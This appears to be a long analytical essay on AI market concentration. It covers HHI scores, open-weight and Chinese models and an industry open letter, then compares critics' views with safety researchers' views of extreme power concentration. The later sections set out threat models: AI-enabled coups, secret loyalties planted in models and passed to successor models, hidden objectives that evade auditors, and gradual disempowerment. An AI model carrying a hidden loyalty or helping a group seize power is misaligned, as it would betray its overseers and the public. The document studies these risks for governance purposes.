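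Counting Microsoft and OpenAI as either one supplier or two isn't quite right. Microsoft didn't own OpenAI, and they competed for some of the same customers, but a business that switched from one to the other would still have been using the same model.

### Concentration along the AI stack

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected HHI scores for the whole AI stack. The last column below shows 10,000 divided by each score, which is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score.

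| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% for the largest | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% for the largest | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% for ASML | 10,000 | 1 |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Where a source gives only a combined total for the smaller suppliers, Akimitsu does not square it, so the true concentration scores may be somewhat higher.

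Akimitsu argues that the debate about competition in AI focuses on model developers, the least concentrated part of the stack. Competition law is least effective in the most concentrated parts. An American agency can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it can't create a competitor to ASML. Akimitsu therefore favours export controls, new factories and a wider choice of suppliers.

This challenge applies to some critics more than others. Van der Vlist and colleagues studied cloud platforms, but Myers West and Vipra's 2023 guide to compute covered chip design and manufacture. Akimitsu cites that guide for its description of near-monopolies in the supply chain. A bigger difficulty for the critics is that the companies with the highest scores aren't the ones they usually mean by Big Tech. Amazon, Microsoft and Google depend on TSMC and ASML, directly or through Nvidia, and can't easily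 replace either.

A high score also doesn't show what kind of power a supplier has. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives that market a score of 9,804. In 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large rise in its price would hardly affect AI companies, but losing access to it could harm them. For minerals, the index measures countries' shares rather than companies', so fifty competing Chinese refiners would count as one producer. That makes sense for assessing the risk of export bans, but not for assessing power over prices.

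The concentration of AI models also depends on whether it is measured by company or by country. Many companies released frontier models in 2025, and the HHI for developers, by number of releases, was only about 490. But Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, so the HHI by country was at least about 4,040.

### What market shares leave out

Akimitsu's score for model use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. People who sign up for such a service are among the least likely to be locked in to one company. The figures leave out anybody who uses the ChatGPT app or gets a model through an existing contract with Microsoft. Akimitsu calls the score a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform.

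OpenRouter also measures how much text the models process, whereas critics who study rent care more about who gets paid. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If a developer got two-thirds of its output from GLM-5.2 and the rest from Fable 5, Anthropic would supply a third of the output but receive about 85 percent of the money paid for it.

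Market shares are also a poor measure of how easily customers can leave. The cloud market's score of 1,410 is below the American threshold, but the CMA found that hardly any UK customers switch provider. The index also leaves out ties between companies in different markets. Amazon's investment in Anthropic, for example, changes neither the cloud index nor the model index, although it may affect both markets.

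Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map such ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 large model developers and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about them from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships each document described. After removing duplicates and organisations that rarely appeared, they had 37,472 links among 4,520 organisations.

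A table of market shares would not show some of these links. The data-labelling company Scale AI has prepared training data for rivals OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. ByteDance, which develops its own models, has used OpenAI's through a licence from Microsoft. Cen and colleagues found that links were most concentrated in computing and hardware, followed by models. Their finding agrees with Akimitsu about chips, but it makes models look more concentrated than the OpenRouter figures do.

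The ranking of models may partly result from the method, because a search that starts with model developers will find many links to model developers. The data omit private deals, and a press release may describe a partnership that produces little. The extraction seems fairly reliable. Cen and colleagues checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed every detail they checked in 45. They found one mistake and couldn't check the other four.

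The critics' best reply to Akimitsu is that few companies can afford to train the next generation of models. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of the dozen or so suppliers on OpenRouter couldn't spend that much. Market share also leaves out unreleased models, which may still help their developers build the next ones.

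These replies show that a low score is weak evidence that nobody has power. They don't show how much power anyone has, and a high score can't show that either, since a better or cheaper product can also win a company a large share. Akimitsu also cites research by Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, which found that national concentration in American industries rose from 1990 to 2014 while local concentration fell. A national chain can have both effects when it opens a shop in a town with one rival.

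### Why the model market might still become concentrated

Korinek and Vipra, an economist and a technology policy researcher, give an economic explanation for the concentration that critics fear. Training a model is expensive no matter how many people use it, but each answer costs little. Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving a customer costs $12 a year. To break even in one year, a developer would have to charge each customer $212 if it had 10 million customers, but only $32 if it had 100 million. A developer can also adapt the same model for hospitals, banks and hotels, which spreads the training cost over more customers.

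Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for the leading models had roughly tripled each year. They conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. For example, if developers together earn $20 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend $2 billion a year to keep up, there is room for ten. If those earnings double each year while the cost of keeping up triples, there will be room for only six after one year, four after two and two after three. If earnings instead quadruple each year, there will be room for thirteen after one year.

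So the outcome depends on whether income or cost grows faster. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. That doesn't mean the market has room for more companies, since some of Anthropic's growth may have been taken from its rivals.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with earlier digital platforms, where years of fierce, unprofitable competition left one or a few survivors. User habit could lead to the same outcome in AI, although network effects are weaker and they don't think users' data are the main source of improvement. They also describe a possible intelligence feedback loop, in which the company with the best model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals can. Its lead could keep growing if further progress doesn't become much harder.

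They also worry about vertical integration, because a cloud company that develops models could deny rivals computing power or favour its own products. But integration may also lower prices, since customers pay one company's profit margin instead of two. Contracts between cloud companies and developers could have both effects.

The market for models has so far become more competitive. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described GPT-4 as having a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding, which suggests that a newcomer could catch up with enough money.

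The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight, and none kept that position for more than a few months at a time. But chips, cloud computing and skilled people remained concentrated. The OECD expects the risks from this concentration to grow, especially if companies give selected partners early access to their most capable models.

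The leading models are also close in quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, OpenAI's 1,481 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent. These comparisons may miss differences on tasks that take hours, where a small advantage at each step can add up.

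### What a download provides

An open-weight model lets people use a company's work without asking the company each time. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the critics' main argument about such models in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that openness can help people inspect, reuse and build on a system, but argue that openness alone doesn't change the concentration of power in AI, because a model is only one part of what a developer needs.

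| Part | What someone who downloads a model gets | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, to run and adapt | A say in whether the next version is open |
| Data | Sometimes a description, seldom the full collection | The means to repeat the training |
| Labour | The benefit of past ratings and corrections | Workers to supply new ones |
| Software tools | Free programs such as PyTorch | Much influence over how companies develop the tools |
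| Compute | Nothing | The chips and data centres |

The meaning of "open" is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires code, parameters and information about the training data, so a model released with only its parameters doesn't qualify (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). Meta described its Llama models as open source, although their licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, such as its largest rivals in social media.

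The article's title goes too far, because downloading a model does transfer some power to the user. If the company behind the hotel chatbot pays OpenAI for each answer, OpenAI can raise its price or withdraw the model. If the company instead downloads a model with a permissive licence, the model's developer can do neither. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* adds that researchers can check open models for biases and adapt the models to languages and settings that commercial developers neglect.

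The chatbot company still needs chips, but many cloud companies can rent them to it. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, points out that competition between hosts keeps the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it. No single developer can set the price. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West are therefore right that compute remains a source of power, while open weights reduce the power of the model's developer.

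Small models also reduce dependence on the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models. A newsroom that runs one on its own computer doesn't need services from OpenAI or Amazon, although it probably still needs an Nvidia chip.

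### The Chinese models

When Widder, Whittaker and Myers West published their article, Meta was the best-known supplier of open-weight models. Chinese companies have since provided a harder test of their argument. In January 2025 DeepSeek, owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

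DeepSeek also reported unusually low training costs, including about $5.6 million for the model on which it built R1. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and analysts later questioned the company's claims. Between 24 and 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Many investors evidently thought AI might need fewer chips than they had expected.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on one broad index of model performance. Taboga compares how investors reacted to the two releases:

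| Change in share price | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | –17.0% | –4.6% |
| Microsoft | –2.1% | –0.5% |
| Alphabet | –4.2% | –6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | –0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | –17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | –35.1% |

MiniMax and Zhipu AI are Chinese developers without large businesses outside AI, and Zhipu had the best open-weight model before K3. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has large cloud and shopping businesses. K3 wasn't especially cheap, so it gave investors less reason to doubt future demand for chips. Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them. The companies best placed to keep their profits have something else to sell, such as computing, office software or a service that customers trust.

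The share prices fit this explanation but don't prove it. Companies also announced earnings in both periods, and during the second, chip shares fell more widely and fighting resumed between the United States and Iran. Taboga doesn't try to separate these effects.

Moonshot's later experience supports Widder, Whittaker and Myers West more directly. It had a leading model but too little computing capacity to serve all the customers it attracted, so it had to stop accepting new subscriptions for a time.

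K3's size would make it hard for anyone else to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory on those chips, so just loading the model would take three servers, which would cost about $1 million at 2023 prices. Newer chips hold more, and a small company could rent them, but it would then depend on a cloud provider again.

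The supply of open models has itself become concentrated. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), people and programs downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times in February 2026, compared with 71.2 million times for models from the eight other leading open-model developers combined. Qwen therefore had about 68 percent of the group's downloads, which alone contributes nearly 4,700 points to the group's HHI.

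Researchers seem to have similar preferences. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used a single family of models and found that Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices, and Chinese models together for about 60 percent.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers the whole history of downloads from Hugging Face, found that concentration fell steeply, particularly in early 2024. The two results could both be correct. Thousands of small developers publish models, so the whole market can become less concentrated while one company dominates among the large suppliers. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since an automated system may download the same file many times, while a model downloaded once can serve thousands of people.

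The Chinese models show that American companies can't keep advanced AI to themselves, but they are weaker evidence that power is leaving large technology companies. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and Korinek and Vipra list it and Tencent among Moonshot's investors. A hotel in Spain that switches from OpenAI to Qwen depends less on an American company, but Alibaba still decides whether to release the next version of Qwen.

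### Distillation and falling costs

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps newcomers catch up. At Fable 5's price in July 2026, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, not counting the charge for the questions. By comparison, Taboga cites estimates of $79 million to $192 million for the compute used to train three leading models of 2023 and 2024. Distillation costs more than the price of the answers, however, because the developer also has to train or download a model to start from, choose useful questions and discard bad answers.

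Taboga considers it an open question how well distillation works and what it costs in total. If it works very well, a company that spends billions on a new model may have only months to profit before cheaper imitations arrive. But distilling a model requires seeing its answers, so the company can slow imitators by keeping its best model private or offering it only to selected customers.

Older capabilities also become cheaper without distillation, as chips improve and developers find more efficient methods. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

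Some costs have fallen even faster. According to Epoch AI, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites slower falls on other tasks, of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold a year on another.

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The OECD's figures differ from Epoch AI's largely because Epoch AI looks for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while the OECD tracks prices across the market, where many customers move to newer and more expensive models. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models has instead risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

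Whether cheap older models disperse power depends on what people need them for. A hotel chatbot has to answer questions about breakfast and cancellations. Once a model can do that well, the hotel gains little from a better one, and a growing number of suppliers can compete for the hotel's business. The same is true of transcribing interviews or sorting invoices. For such work, falling costs are a strong objection to the claim that a few companies will control access to AI.

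Other work depends on having a better model than someone else. A bank that defends itself with a cheap model from last year may lose to a hacker with this year's. A laboratory with a better model may make discoveries first. Outside researchers can't use an older system to check a company's claims about its newest one. In these cases, a year's delay can leave power with whoever controls the most advanced models. Stanford HAI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

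Cheaper answers don't necessarily reduce the income of those who own chips and data centres either. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold and people run 20 times as many tasks, total spending rises by about half. The OECD notes that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots. Taboga found that in the 18 months after DeepSeek R1's release, use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models also grew and demand for AI chips didn't fall. Investors who sold Nvidia shares because models had become cheaper seem to have been wrong.

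### The Open Weights letter

A week after Moonshot announced K3, 25 companies and other organisations signed an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, the non-profit Mozilla and several start-ups. The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, help start-ups and researchers get compute, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. It doesn't mention China, though Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that politicians in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese AI at the time.

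The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition spreads the benefits of AI instead of leaving them "concentrated in a few hands". They admit that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that outsiders can find flaws in open systems that they would miss in closed ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave similar reasons when he shared the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

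The largest signatories also have commercial reasons to want free models. If the hotel chatbot company no longer pays for its model, it can lower its prices, sign up more hotels and rent more computing. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that provide that computing, and Microsoft rents it out through Azure. Shepard notes that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's sales. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without losing its main income. Korinek and Vipra add that Meta had started late and the first version of Llama was clearly behind, so offering it for free was the only way for Meta to matter in the market.

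Scott (2026) reports in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that more than 270 organisations had signed the letter by August. Microsoft's copy lists Amazon, Google and OpenAI as signatories, but not Anthropic. Amazon and Google rent out computing, so their interests resemble Microsoft's. Simple self-interest explains OpenAI's signature less well, because OpenAI mostly sells access to closed models, although it has also released open-weight ones.

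Scott sees the letter as part of a two-tier arrangement, in which customisable models embed AI throughout society while a few companies build the most advanced systems. The letter partly supports this reading, because it recommends keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. But that is also sensible advice for a business that wants to save money, so it isn't evidence of a plan to limit frontier development to a few companies.

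The signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong. Small companies and universities would lose a great deal if governments restricted open models, and many would have to go back to paying a few developers. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says it is reasonable to worry that the US government might impose such restrictions.

The letter says much less about the parts of the stack that its largest signatories control. It says open weights will encourage competition in chips and cloud services, but it doesn't ask Nvidia to make its software work on rival chips or Microsoft to change the licensing terms that make Azure cheaper for many businesses. It also doesn't commit any signatory to releasing a model, so Meta and Microsoft can support openness in general and still decide whether to release each better model they train.

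## How safety researchers describe concentrated AI power, and where the critics differ

Safety researchers worry that a small group could use advanced AI to gain far more control than any company has today, and that everyone else might never regain that control. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a group that kept a sufficiently capable model to itself could replace them, along with most other human workers.

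### How automation could concentrate power

Rose Hadshar describes this danger in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Her argument starts with labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of such projects have to convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable, but a group with enough capable AI systems would not have to convince anybody.

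Human labour might also lose much of its value. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year from their work, about half of world output. If AI did most of this work and one developer collected a tenth of that sum, it would take in $5 trillion a year, more than seven times the revenue of Walmart, which had the highest revenue of any company when Hadshar wrote.

One developer might also pull far ahead of the others. Safety researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for a very fast version of the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which AI helps build better AI. A rival that started a few months later might never catch up, unless the explosion soon stopped.

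A group with such advantages could use its AI workforce to seize a government, or become rich enough to ignore one. If a country produced slightly more than half of the world's output and doubled its economy every year, while the rest of the world grew by 10 percent a year, it would have 99 percent of world output within eight years. Hadshar considers this possible but difficult, because the country would have to stop its technology from spreading and give up some of the gains from trade.

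People also can't resist what they don't know about. Companies and governments could keep their best AI systems secret, and AI advisers could subtly favour the companies that built them. Hadshar doubts that this would concentrate power on its own, but it could make a power grab or a build-up of wealth harder to stop.

Hadshar accepts that none of this may happen. AI might not become capable enough, voters and the media might manage to defend their power, and would-be dictators might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them. The timing is also uncertain. In an older survey cited in the article, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same odds for the full automation of labour only by 2116. Because the two questions are so similar, the 69-year gap makes either answer hard to rely on.

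### Coups and gradual disempowerment

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine sudden seizures of power. Even today a coup can succeed with very few people if other forces stay out of the way. Ten soldiers carried one out in Ghana in 1981. Advanced AI could remove the need for human supporters altogether:

- A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey the head of state instead of the law.
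- Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to later models that they help to build.
- A few people could keep exclusive access to systems that are much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The evidence for secret loyalties is modest so far. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but Hadshar notes that these examples are very basic and easy to detect. An auditor with limited access and weaker models might miss a more sophisticated hidden objective.

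Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without anybody trying to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. Businesses supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, businesses would have less reason to serve people, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to them.

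Competition would drive this process. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Companies that profit from automation would then have more money to lobby for laws that favour it. Young people might stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers depend on AI even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich for a while as they lost influence, but might later be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could outbid them.

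*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A war or a long chip shortage could interrupt it. Partial automation would still weaken workers' bargaining position, but people would keep more influence than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Comparing the two accounts

The critics' theories of data, infrastructure and rent differ from these accounts on almost every point:

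| | Critical scholars | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What is concentrated | Compute, data, money and expertise | Control of AI that can replace people |
| Who holds it | Mainly Big Tech | A few executives or officials, one country, or eventually AI systems themselves |
| When the harm occurs | Now | Mostly once AI can do much more human work |
| Mechanism | Lock-in, rent, lobbying and influence over research | Power grabs, extreme wealth, interference with knowledge, and people becoming unnecessary |
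| Evidence | Contracts, market data, documents and interviews | Forecasts, historical comparisons, scenarios and experiments on models |
| Remedies | Competition law, public alternatives and collective bargaining | Audits for hidden loyalties, AI that obeys the law, and wider access to the best models |

Hadshar observes that no company earns even 1 percent of world output. Walmart's revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6 percent of $110 trillion, and this overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of goods Walmart buys from other companies. Anthropic's revenue, annualized from the third quarter of 2026, would be only about 0.06 percent. But revenue is a poor measure of dependence. ASML's sales are also a tiny fraction of world output, yet no other company can supply its most advanced machines. Hadshar's comparison shows how much more concentrated power could become, but it doesn't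 show that today's concentration is harmless. Hadshar calls today's concentration a problem in its own right.

Hadshar also calls the field neglected. In September 2025 a few dozen people were working on it, and the only public grant programme Hadshar knew of was worth $4 million. The AI Now Institute has studied corporate control of AI since 2017. Hadshar acknowledges that many people work on milder forms of concentrated power, but counts only those who study the extreme form that AI could cause. That count is reasonable, but the article's reading list leaves out the critics' studies of the companies. Those studies offer some of the best evidence on how companies gain influence over one another and over governments, which is how an extreme concentration of power might begin.

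The critics' claims are easier to check because they concern companies and contracts that exist. Safety researchers can't observe a coup by AI systems that nobody has built, but they can test parts of their argument. They can plant a hidden loyalty in a model and see whether auditors find it. They can also watch whether labour's share of income falls, and whether the leading developer's advantage grows as AI does more of that developer's research. The OECD has found that no developer stays in front for long, which so far is evidence against a runaway lead.

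The two sides' main disagreement depends on how much human work AI will replace. Suppose fifty companies compete to sell AI that can do any job. None could charge much, and the market would be healthy by the usual measures, but workers would have lost their bargaining power. If instead one company had a monopoly on AI that can't replace most workers, it could charge high prices, but people could still strike and vote for a government that would break it up. Competition law would help in the second case but do little in the first. Collective ownership, which Verdegem proposes, could help in both, because people would receive income from the AI that replaced them.

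Some safety researchers describe mechanisms that the critics would recognise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country could make a temporary lead permanent by buying up semiconductor materials, filing enormous numbers of patents or shaping regulation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a safety textbook, lists concentrated power among the risks that could arise even if no single AI system behaved badly. On the critics' side, *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, similarly describes the scale of AI development as a barrier to others and argues that dominant companies influence policy through the stories they tell about AI.

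### A government that relies on one company

Suppose a welfare ministry uses one developer's model to decide claims, look for fraud and brief the minister, and has cut its staff from 10,000 to 500.

The critics would start with lock-in. Most of the people who knew the old system have left, so the developer can raise its price. The 500 remaining officials may be unable to explain to a claimant why the model refused a claim. These harms can occur without more advanced AI or bad intentions. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a similar loss of civilian control, in which officials keep their formal authority but AI infrastructure and its providers determine which choices are feasible.

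Safety researchers would ask whose instructions the model follows. In Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, the company Apex supplies AI advisers to a council that oversees American AI development. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse, and the president drops the proposal. The danger could also come from a minister. Some of the 9,500 officials who left might have refused an unlawful order to stop paying benefits to the government's opponents, but a model trained to obey the minister would carry it out.

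Both sides would probably want the ministry to have a second supplier, outside auditors and enough staff to manage without the model. They might disagree about replacing it with an open-weight model on the ministry's own computers. The critics would welcome the ministry's freedom from the developer's prices, but the change would also let the minister remove any restrictions the developer had built in. Such restrictions can protect citizens by allowing a company to refuse a government, even though nobody elected the company.

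Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) disagreed about how the military could use the company's models. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). It could be both a private company setting terms for an elected government, as a critic might see it, and a government trying to remove a check on its own power, as a safety researcher might.

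### When one side's remedy worsens the other's problem

The remedies conflict most clearly over compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments could use chips to control dangerous AI. Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied as easily as data or algorithms. A government can find the large data centres that advanced training requires, measure their capacity and stop particular buyers from getting chips. The supply chain is also so concentrated that a government has few companies to supervise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats access to AI chips as a key means of control.

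Sastry and colleagues discuss mild measures, such as having cloud companies report very large training runs and creating an international registry of who owns AI chips. They also discuss more drastic ones, such as requiring several parties to approve a risky run before it begins or letting an authority disable chips remotely. The researchers disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

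Such controls could stop a reckless developer from training a dangerous model, but they would also let whoever ran them decide who may develop advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might capture the regulator and that central control could help a government suppress dissent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that academic and open-source research could suffer, and that remote disabling would give the United States and a few other chip-producing states power over everyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI treaties, by contrast works with the consent of governments and can't switch off their reactors.

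The concentrated supply chain that worries the critics is therefore useful to anyone who wants to govern compute. If competition authorities created ten rivals to Nvidia and TSMC, a safety regulator would have many more companies to watch. Sastry and colleagues also describe control over computation as "fairly widely distributed" despite this supply chain, but critics who study the three largest cloud companies would probably disagree.

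Sastry and colleagues would limit the danger mainly by leaving small users alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for identity checks on foreign customers who bought enough cloud computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues say this much computing would cost at least $100 million, but their own assumptions put it at about $520 million, far beyond the means of a university laboratory. At 30 percent of its top speed, an H100 chip does about 297 trillion operations a second, so the job would take some 94 million chip-hours at $5.60 each.

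However, a fixed threshold covers less over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold to a ninth of its old level, but it would have to supervise many more developers. If it left the threshold alone, the rule would still cover the most capable new models, because their developers keep using more compute.

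The critics' remedies can create dangers too. Public computing and open-weight models would let more people build on advanced AI, including some who want to make weapons. Breaking up a leading developer could produce several companies that neglect safety as they race one another. Hadshar accepts that a sole developer would face less of this pressure, but replies that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless. Safety researchers also face a conflict within their own agenda, because government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

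Many remedies don't involve this trade-off. Ending cloud companies' charges for moving data would help customers without giving anyone access to a dangerous model. Hadshar also recommends protecting whistleblowers and writing government contracts so that neither side gains too much influence, and both fit the critics' aims.

### How separate the research communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified the authors by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

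They also found that 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links. The share was 21.5 percent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so the lower figure is good evidence of separation between the two groups.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that the connection depends on a few people is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9 percent with random labels. Most of this dependence therefore comes from the network's general shape, in which a few people have many co-authors. Also, 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields.

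*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) compares research on AI safety and AI ethics, using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety grew from 34 papers (0.5 percent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025, overtaking ethics, which had 1,213 that year. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 percent of safety papers and 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the field's definition of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe.

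Part of the gap comes from definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk by itself as such a harm. They also usually classed papers on social bias as ethics. They tried to allow for this by separately recording how each paper described racial harm, and only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described that harm in terms of safety. The study also found that safety researchers published little on the catastrophes they warn about, with just 28 safety papers on biological weapons, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities and methods of keeping AI under control combined.

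Neither study directly compares the critics with researchers like Hadshar. About 65 percent of the ethics papers that Silva and Oduro found were on fairness or privacy, and only 58 papers were mainly about labour and data work. Many critics publish in media and communication journals, and Hadshar wrote for a website. The studies therefore show a broader division between concern about present harms and concern about future ones, but leave out most writing on concentrated power itself.

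### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical precautions |
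|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition among developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

When all the experts chose their three main worries from the full list, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. The four severity scores are too close for their order to mean much. But the panel rated concentrated power and racing about equally severe, so it would probably hesitate to fight concentrated power by encouraging a faster race.

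The 18 percent estimate covers outcomes less extreme than a few people taking over the world, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also defined power centralisation to include an unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert who feared a coup and one who objected to Amazon's profits would have been rating the same risk. The panel may have been unusually worried, because its members chose to take part and rated severity only for risks in their own areas.

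The experts considered companies that supply computing and data among the least vulnerable to AI's risks and gave them comparatively little responsibility for preventing harm. The critics would give cloud companies much more responsibility. Saeri and colleagues do agree with the critics that technical safeguards inside a model can't change the structure of a market, and they point to competition policy and labour protections instead.

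### Attempts to join the two agendas

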